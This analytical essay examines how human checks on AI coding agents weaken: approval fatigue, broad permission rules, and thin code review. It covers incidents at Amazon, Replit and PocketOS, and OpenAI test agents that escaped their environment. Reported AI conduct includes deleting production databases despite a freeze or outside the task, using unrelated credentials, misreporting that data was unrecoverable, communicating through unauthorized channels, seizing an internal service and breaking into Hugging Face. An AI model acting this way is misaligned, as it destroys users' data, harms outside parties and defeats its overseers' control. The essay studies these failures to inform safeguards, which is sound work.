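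Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but at that rate an agent would still take about eight irreversible actions in every thousand.

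### Requests, plans and standing rules

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks. The company interprets the difference as a sign that people approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, but developers also have more reasons to reject a plan. They can reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong design, whereas most single commands give them no grounds for objection. The 39% rejection rate does show that people will read and refuse a request when it is in plain language, comes before the work starts and concerns something they have an opinion about.

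Many users had stopped permission requests from appearing. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Some of these rules are much broader than they look. A user who tires of approving Python scripts can allow every command that starts with "python". This permits nearly anything, since a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger. The user may still believe that least privilege is in force, because the rule names only one tool. Anthropic found that 43% had rules of this kind and another 5% allowed any shell command, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

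Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and it chose which ones to release. Still, the logs have one advantage over a survey, because they record what people did rather than what they remember. The company also gives a commercial reason for the change. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive already, but whether or not auto mode caused the difference, a manager who sees it has a reason to want fewer requests. At Gusto, the payroll company, the motive was partly safety, because constant requests had been pushing engineers to turn the checks off completely.

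### What developers report about themselves

Logs don't record whether a person read a request before approving it, so researchers have surveyed developers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports the answers of 203 developers, recruited in August and September 2026 through social media and a paid survey platform. Of them, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was lower for any single type, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

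Developers who reviewed code closely did not reliably review their agents' actions closely. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete a folder and leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer could read every line and never learn of it. The habit of inspecting diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in each file, did seem to carry over to actions. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

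Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). Relative to the 43% group, this corresponds to a rate of about 68%, so the adjustment barely narrowed the gap.

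Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Most worryingly, they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other developers did.

The researchers do not claim that doing dangerous work or knowing about incidents makes people careless. They surveyed each person only once, so they cannot tell which came first, and some developers may know about incidents because their own agents caused them. People who tend to agree with survey questions would also report more incidents and more unread approvals. The researchers treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake, because it can be sensible for familiar or harmless actions. They did not ask whether people had written standing rules, which would change which approval requests they still saw. Claude Code, which 79% of respondents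 used, also changed its default during the survey, so "approving" an action may have meant different things to different respondents.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but the researchers think the true share is higher because people seldom like to admit this.

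The interviewees gave two main reasons, repetition and deadlines. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything." A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Production pressure also appeared in the larger survey, where half of the respondents sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who did so more readily also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

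Developers relax some checks more than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, 82% were more willing to approve actions in an isolated environment, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Saving attention for dangerous requests is a good strategy for people who can recognize them, but Anthropic's paid testers mostly failed to recognize them.

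### Reports of lost and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these checks fail. It covers 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Most of the 290 came from bug reports on GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss their code.

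Many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness around it in 218, and the user's review of its requests in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on auto-approve, which programmers call "YOLO mode", for "you only live once".

In 31 reports, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A more attentive reviewer would have seen the same short command and had no better reason to refuse it. So some failures that look like carelessness happen because reviewers don't have the information they need.

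The 80 reports with auto-approve make up 28% of the total, but judging the setting's risk also requires knowing how many people use it. If 25% of all sessions run with checks off, as in Anthropic's August figures, the odds comparison from the accident cases gives (80/210) ÷ (25/75), or about 1.1, which would mean almost no added risk. The comparison is far too rough to rule out added risk, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, they may not always mention the user's settings, and the 25% comes from one product at a later date.

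### Code review in open-source projects

Code review leaves more public traces than action approval. In open-source projects, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, other people can comment on it, and an authorized person merges it into the shared code. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pull requests from the same projects over the same period: those a person wrote alone, those a person submitted with an AI agent as co-author, and those an agent submitted under its own account.

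| | Person alone | Person with an agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 140,042 | 19,263 | 4,751 |
| Share of pull requests that projects accepted | 83% | 81% | 55% |
| Merged without comment or review from anyone else | 20% | 79% | 2% |
| Average time to merge | 3.1 days | 0.4 days | 2.4 days |

Review differed sharply between the second and third columns. Projects nearly always commented on changes that came openly from an agent, and rejected almost half of them. When a person submitted AI-assisted code under their own name, nobody else commented on four out of five of the merged changes. Perhaps project members assume that the person has already checked the code. If so, code review no longer adds a second check to the contributor's own.

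A more innocent explanation, which Gao and colleagues suspect, is that people use agents for easy tasks, which need less discussion. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. The fastest merges were AI-assisted changes from people who had not written any of the project's existing code. These went in after about four hours, compared with almost four days for similar newcomers working without AI. Projects do not usually accept code from strangers that fast. Some of these "newcomers" may be recent employees with the right to merge their own work, or established members using a second account, since the researchers did not match up usernames. Only 1,797 people submitted the AI-assisted changes, so a few projects with loose habits could account for much of the gap.

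Other researchers found a much smaller difference. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) also compared changes within the same projects and found that 71% of agents' changes received a review, a slightly higher share than for people's changes. But 58% of the reviewed agent changes were reviewed only by other agents. A person took part in the remaining 42%, compared with 47% of the reviews of people's changes. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work gave the agent instructions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

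These studies show that agents now do much of the code review, both for people's code and for other agents' code. They do not show that people have stopped reviewing AI-written code. Whether agent review still serves the purpose of the two-person rule depends on how independent the reviewing agent is. If it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may miss the same mistakes.

Few projects had decided any of this deliberately. Gao and colleagues sampled 145 projects whose contributor documents mentioned agents and found guidance on using them in only 19. Most of the 19 asked contributors to disclose AI use or explained how to set up the tools. Four added their guidance only after AI-assisted changes had begun to arrive. These projects fit the pattern of gradual acceptance less well than the pattern of rules that do not cover the tool, since most never had a limit to relax.

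### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Some software teams had good reason to drop a check long before agents arrived. Many companies require a senior manager or a "change advisory board" outside the team to approve each change to a live system. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now part of Google, surveys software teams about their practices and results. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that the program's 2019 research found that these outside approvals slowed teams down and found no evidence that their changes failed less often.

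DORA's explanation is that teams waiting for approval save up their changes and release them in large batches. A large batch is more likely to contain a fault, and the fault is harder to find. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by three of the researchers, called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

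That verdict is stronger than the evidence, which consists of survey correlations. A real effect can exist without showing up as a correlation. DORA notes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If boards prevent some failures, but companies with fragile systems are the most likely to set them up, the two effects could cancel, leaving companies with and without boards with about the same failure rate. A failure rate also counts a brief slowdown the same as a lost database, and a board might be worth having just to prevent the more serious failures.

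Forrester's *The New Change Management* gives some independent support. The research firm's survey found that sending every change to a board did not correlate with failure rates or availability, but that effective change management was among the strongest correlates of availability. The problem seems to be applying the same heavy process to every change, regardless of risk.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the team review each change when the author submits it, backed by automated tests and monitoring. A teammate probably understands the change, while a member of a distant approval board may not, so this comes closer to what NIST means by two-person control. The research is a fair argument for replacing board approval with code review, but it does not support dropping code review.

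Agents are now putting pressure on code review too. In *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, counts it among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders have to get past. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

### AI adoption and unstable releases

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, unlike the year before. But adoption was still associated with more instability, meaning that more changes failed or needed unplanned repair. DORA suggests that teams have adapted for speed while the systems around them have not yet caught up. In announcing the report, Google Cloud (2025) says the missing pieces are strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback.

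Harvey was not surprised. He told TechTarget (2025) that "there's always pressure to move faster" and that stability "kind of comes second". The pattern resembles trading a safety gain for speed, except that the surveys show no safety gain. They also cannot show that AI caused the instability, because companies in a hurry may both adopt AI sooner and test less. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) relays a similar message from a May 2026 DORA report, that organizations without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews worsen their existing problems when they adopt AI.

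A higher volume of changes can strain a safeguard even if nobody has relaxed it. At the music service Spotify, the number of code changes merged each month more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Unless a smaller fraction of changes fails, failures more than double too. Spotify responded by reviewing its controls, including testing, monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases. This response is an example of replacing a safeguard, though it is too recent to judge by results.

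Newer figures suggest that other teams have been adapting as well. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026, recorded by CircleCI, which sells such tests. The success rate on teams' main branches, the shared versions of their code, had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were running more checks per change and repairing broken code sooner. Code can pass its tests and still fail for customers, and CircleCI benefits when people believe in testing. But the figures come from logged runs rather than people's recollections, and they are about a year newer than DORA's surveys. The instability of 2025 may have been part of a period of adjustment.

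### Less care, or care of another kind

Developers who approve requests without reading them may have become careless, or, as Anthropic argues, they may have started monitoring the agent's work as a whole instead of each request. If Anthropic is right, they have replaced one safeguard with another, possibly a better one, since a person who sees the whole task can notice an error that no single command reveals.

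Decent evidence suggests that developers watch agents as they work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 57% of respondents said they followed the agent's output and intervened when needed. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents at work. In Anthropic's logs, people step in more often as they gain experience.

Developers mostly watch for the quality of the agent's work. In the larger survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. The researchers tested 110 pairings between the freedom developers gave their agents and the safeguards they used, such as restricted access or extra review. They found no significant association, though a positive one would be expected if developers were compensating for unread approvals. Only 20% of the developers kept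 or checked a log of what their agents did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40% sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring of any kind.

Monitoring also comes too late for some kinds of harm. Grigorev stopped his agent when it began to build everything twice, but watching it did not help once he had approved "destroy". Among the file reports collected by Zhong and colleagues where the outcome was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, yet 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. In 68% of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, so a user who relied on its account of the work would have had no warning.

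Experienced developers probably pay closer attention to the overall direction of the work and less to whether each step is safe. This is reasonable for mistakes in code, which later review and tests can catch. But those checks come too late to prevent a deleted database or a leaked password, and the existing figures do not show how often reduced attention leads to such harm.

The two explanations do make different predictions, which better data could test.

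| What to measure | If care is eroding | If people are moving to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that users stop before they finish | Fewer or no more as users gain experience | More as users gain experience |
| Who approves requests without reading them | Anyone who has answered many requests | Mainly people who watch the agent closely |
| Where people turn on auto-approve | On all kinds of work | Mainly where they can undo mistakes |
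| Serious harm per session, on tasks of equal difficulty | Rises with experience | Stays level or falls |

*From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes two of these tests as hypotheses for later work: that developers who monitor agents review requests less closely, and that developers review less closely as requests pile up within a session. The experiment with paid testers already supports the second, but it could not show whether testers would have stopped a bad action after approving it. A company could test this by placing harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the real sessions of consenting employees and counting both refusals and interruptions.

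Anthropic may already have some of the data needed to tell whether developers were reviewing approval requests or mostly clicking through them. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while large business customers were to keep the old default for at least some weeks longer. That delay provides a comparison group that did not choose its own setting, which the February study lacked. If approvals had been taking up attention that developers could now give to monitoring, those who switched should have started stopping more harmful actions partway through, after allowing for the ones the classifier blocks. If they had mostly been clicking through, removing the requests should have had little effect on how often they intervened.

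## Incidents with AI agents at companies

Accounts of particular incidents sometimes show who in a company decided that a check was unnecessary. Usage logs don't show this, though they do show how often developers let agents work alone. Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents played a part in the loss of live systems or data at Amazon, at the small software company PocketOS, and in an app that a customer was building on the coding service Replit. The people involved have described these incidents publicly but disagree about some of the causes.

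### Amazon's December outage

A 13-hour outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI coding tool. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without intervening. Employees said that the agents had the same permissions as their engineers and that neither change needed the usual second approval.

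Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. The tool failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and no customer asked about the failure. Amazon did not say in these statements whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro not to ask.

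These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The broad role explains why Kiro was able to carry out the deletion, but not why it did so. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a second reviewer might have questioned it. Even in Amazon's version, a safety norm failed, because the role was broader than the principle of least privilege allows.

It is less clear what happened to the two-person rule. Employees said a second approval was normal, yet Amazon said it made peer review for production access mandatory only after the outage. Both statements could be true if the earlier rule covered changes that went through the usual release process, but not engineers who already had direct access to production. In that case nobody relaxed the rule, because it had never covered the access Kiro used. If Amazon instead exempted agents from a rule that applied to people, it did relax the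 rule. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer" or whether the new requirement covers access by an agent, so the engineer running the agent might still be the only person to review a change.

Amazon denies that the other incident affected AWS, but not that it occurred. The company first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its public statement then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

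Nobody outside Amazon can check the employees' account, since they spoke anonymously. Some of them doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, which may have biased their account. Amazon also has a reason to play down Kiro's part, because it sells Kiro to customers.

### The March outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's shopping site then had four high-severity incidents in one week, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that more than 22,000 people reported trouble to the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

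On 10 March, Amazon's retail technology teams reviewed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. An internal document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. It is unclear from the two versions of the document whether the deletion was concealment, as it appears, or a correction. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store.

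The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level Amazon engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code.

Part of the disagreement may be explained by a 90-day "code safety reset" that NDTV, citing Business Insider, says covered 335 critical systems. During the reset, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that engineers do not need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. Both accounts would be consistent with a temporary rule for all changes to critical systems, whether written by people or AI. Amazon probably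 tightened review of its most important retail systems, but the evidence that it singled out AI is much weaker.

In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let the team's error spread further than it should have. An engineer who read the wiki page directly could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's date and doubted the advice. An AI answer based on the page may leave out the date.

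### Pressure to use the tools

Amazon had set a goal that 80% of its developers would use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked their progress closely, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the target could rise as more developers adopted the tools. Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026, after its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff that gains from AI would let it employ fewer people.

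An adoption target is an unusual form of production pressure because it rewards the use of a tool rather than the amount of work done. It can still weaken a safety norm, because a manager whose team is below target has a reason to remove anything that makes the tool slow or annoying, such as an extra approval. The target measures use, while the harm from a bad change appears later and elsewhere. David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, similarly told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code AI helps them produce, but not what happens afterwards.

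The link between Amazon's AI usage target and the December outage remains a guess. An engineer could meet the target of using AI once a week without ever giving an agent access to a production system. No published account says that the engineers used Kiro because of the target, or that anyone waived an approval to meet it. Most of the October layoffs were of middle managers, and no source shows that they left a team short of reviewers. Amazon could test for a link by checking its own records to see whether the teams under most pressure to raise their usage also gave agents wider access or had more outages.

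### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build business software. In July 2025, he was making an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about his progress on X. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's restore function.

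Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

A large company can usually enforce a code freeze by setting its release system to refuse changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to a language model, which still had the access it needed to make changes. Replit's product also didn't separate test from production, which is a more basic norm. Replit sells its agent partly to people who have never programmed and can't be expected to know that norm, so whether they follow it depends on the product's defaults.

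### PocketOS: nine seconds and a forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 the company lost its production database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's side, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives that of Railway, the company that hosted the data. They agree on the main sequence:

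1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it came across a login credential that did not match.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway.
3. To do so it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
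4. It sent a single delete command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use. Railway's system checked the token and carried out the command at once.
5. The volume held the production database. The backups attached to it disappeared from view too.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest, and he published his account. Railway later recovered all of it from disaster backups stored elsewhere.

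Press reports disagree about which key the agent used. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), for example, mentions an AWS key. Crane and Railway, who were in the best position to know, both describe a Railway token from PocketOS's files. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token could delete a database. Crane writes that Railway never warned him and that its tokens could not be restricted. He says he would not have stored this one if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest access available. But he concedes that the choice was not obvious to someone creating a token, and that the easiest path produced one with too much access.

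Each is partly right. A token limited to the test environment would have kept the agent out of production. But Crane needed to manage domains, presumably including production ones, and the project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by environment rather than by type of action. A production token might therefore have also allowed the agent to delete production storage. Least privilege depends on the vendor offering narrow permissions as well as the customer choosing them.

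Crane emphasizes what he calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that nobody had requested. The list is good evidence that written rules failed to stop the deletion, but it doesn't reliably explain the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will give a plausible one whether or not it is true. Crane draws a sounder lesson elsewhere in the post, that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". He does not say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking, which would help show whether he had also given up action approval.

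### An undo button for people only

Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the decision. Its API had no such grace period, because automated scripts relied on it to carry out commands immediately.

Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer lost production data through the same gap in safeguards. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) wrote on Railway's support forum that a service had two conflicting storage volumes and that, while trying to fix this through the API, "I deleted the wrong one". A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The forum software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it.

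After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that agents move faster than people and that "a human hesitates before a bad command". Hesitation evidently did not protect the customer on the forum, who had already been hurt by the same weakness. Railway fixed it only after an agent had made it widely known.

Railway also began delaying backup deletion. But as of August 2026, Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and advised customers to keep separate copies of their data.

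### The explanations compared

| Case | Norm that existed | What happened to it | Who decided | What was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Separation of test and production; a code freeze | The product did not separate them, and nothing enforced the freeze | Replit, through the product's design | The data; separation of the databases, now automatic |
| AWS, December 2025 | Least privilege; by employees' account, a second approval | The role was too broad, and nobody had to approve the change | Disputed; whoever set the role, or whoever set the policy for agents | The service; peer review for production access |
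| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Review of changes; limits on how far one error can spread | At least one error spread too far | Unknown | The service; updated guidance and, reportedly, two reviews on critical systems |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Least privilege; a 48-hour delay on deletions | The token was too broad, and the delay did not cover the API | Crane, who created the token; Railway, which designed the tokens and the API | The data; the delay, now for the API too |

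The explanation that rules do not reach a new tool fits Replit and PocketOS well, and it fits AWS if the employees are right. A freeze that people would have respected did not stop Replit's agent. Railway's delay protected people who clicked a button, but not those who let a program act for them. However, any missing safeguard can look like a rule that failed to reach the tool, so timing is a stricter test of the explanation. Railway's API lacked the delay before any agent used it, so the company did not relax a norm when agents arrived, although the agents made the existing gap more dangerous.

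Production pressure is a plausible factor at Amazon, where the adoption target and the job cuts are documented, but nobody has tied either to a particular decision. Crane accuses the industry of connecting agents to production faster than it builds safeguards, and notes that Railway had promoted its own connection for AI agents the day before he lost his data. The promotion shows a commercial motive, although the agent did not use that connection.

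Gradual acceptance requires a history of known problems that people decided to live with. Railway is the closest example, since its staff knew that API deletions were permanent and treated this as documented behavior even after a customer lost production data, but that history consists of one forum thread. The Amazon document would be stronger evidence if its description of a trend since the third quarter is accurate, because the company would then have kept releasing AI-assisted changes through several incidents without settled safeguards.

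Limited attention explains little about these incidents. The senior employee's description suggests that nobody was checking Kiro's individual steps, whereas limited attention would explain an engineer approving the deletion without reading the request. The engineer who trusted the AI tool's reading of an old wiki is a better example, though of automation bias rather than fatigue.

None of the cases looks like a justified revision, because no company has published a test showing that its new arrangement was as safe as the old one. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this does not show that mistakes are equally rare with and without them. Amazon's statement also puts the burden of proof on people who want to keep the second approval.

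### Mistakes that people make too

People also take down systems and delete databases without AI. In 2017 a typing error at an Amazon data center in Virginia disrupted companies across the internet, as King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*. News coverage is a poor way to compare these mistakes with those of agents. When an agent deleted PocketOS's volume, millions of people could read about it, but a customer who made much the same mistake eleven days earlier got only a short reply on a support forum. News outlets report deletions by agents, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but not the sessions in which an agent had the same access and deleted nothing.

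A fair comparison would count destructive mistakes per command, for people and agents with the same access doing the same kind of work. Amazon may have the internal records to do this, but it has published no such figures. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told Tech Brew that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate" (*A vibe check for AI coding*). That is a sensible standard for a single change, but if agents make far more changes than staff did, a company can have more failures even if each change is safer.

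Mueller also worried that errors could spread more widely if all the big cloud companies used the same AI coding platform. An engineer's bad habits usually stay within one team, but a weakness in a popular agent is present at every company that uses it.

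## AI laboratories and their own agents

The companies that develop AI agents also run them internally, often in versions that no customer has used and sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident in arguing that AI developers are prone to the normalization of deviance, which Vaughan first described at NASA.

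### Four conditions for drift

Their paper takes four conditions from the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, and looks for each one in AI companies.

- Production pressure: a handful of companies compete to be first, and governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. A test that might delay a release starts to look like an obstacle, and people who urge caution have to prove their case.
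- False assurance from past success: companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable one.
- Structural secrecy: safety staff, product staff and executives work in separate groups with different incentives, so a worrying finding may never reach the people who decide on a release.
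- Weakened independent oversight: developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing employees doing the FAA's safety analysis, and think it may be the most advanced of the four.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The paper cites four works for its claim that the burden of proof has shifted to the cautious. Three of them were published between 2014 and 2018, before companies were racing to sell language models, so they could offer only warnings of such a race. More direct evidence comes from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025) reported his complaint that a company blog post favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is one former employee's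 reading of a general statement and does not show how OpenAI decided on any particular release.

Neither the paper nor Rehberger's essay clearly identifies what AI companies have drifted from. None of the leading companies is much more than ten years old, and the industry has no mature safety standard, so common practice becomes the standard.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of drift exists only after a disaster. They also concede that safety researchers' resignations and companies' rewritten policies are consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions, as well as with drift. AI failures are harder to measure than damage to a rubber seal, and AI developers are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness does not help if the organization's structure stays the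 same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

### Safeguards that OpenAI left off

OpenAI's test measured how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. A model looks less capable than it is if it refuses to attack anything or if a filter blocks its attacks. OpenAI therefore ran the test with models that refused fewer requests, and without the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks. It also left out the standing instructions for its customers' agents to stay within bounds, and the program that reviews those agents' riskier actions. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that it had left these safeguards off intentionally.

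That reason does not explain why the tests also lacked monitoring, since an alarm that only alerts staff would not have lowered a model's score. OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior in most of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. So OpenAI deliberately made an exception for the filters, with good reason, but its monitoring norm did not cover this kind of test. Monitoring also costs money, and OpenAI now estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

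According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI also published a technical report with a dated account of what its staff noticed and did.

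| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized channel to communicate, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service fails, and responders find that agents had taken control of it |
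| 5–6 July | Engineers close the weaknesses they have found |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in; OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were involved |

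On 27 June, the on-call responders had already connected the alert to the test and to the agents' unauthorized communication. OpenAI's report does not explain why the test was allowed to continue. The alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working, because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. NASA's engineers came to see erosion in a similar way, but they did so over several years and recorded each decision to accept it. OpenAI's warnings spanned about six weeks, and no published document shows anyone raising a limit.

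The decision to restart on 7 July is better evidence of structural secrecy. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen some of it in late May. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. It apparently treated the episode as a set of software faults and did not ask why the agents kept looking for ways out. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its loss from leftover test data.

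Production pressure is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledged in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so safety and speed did conflict, but this is not evidence that anyone restarted the tests early to save time.

In its public summary of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Unlike the summary, the report does not admit a failure, because it leaves open whether a reasonable team would have acted.

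### The pause and the new rules

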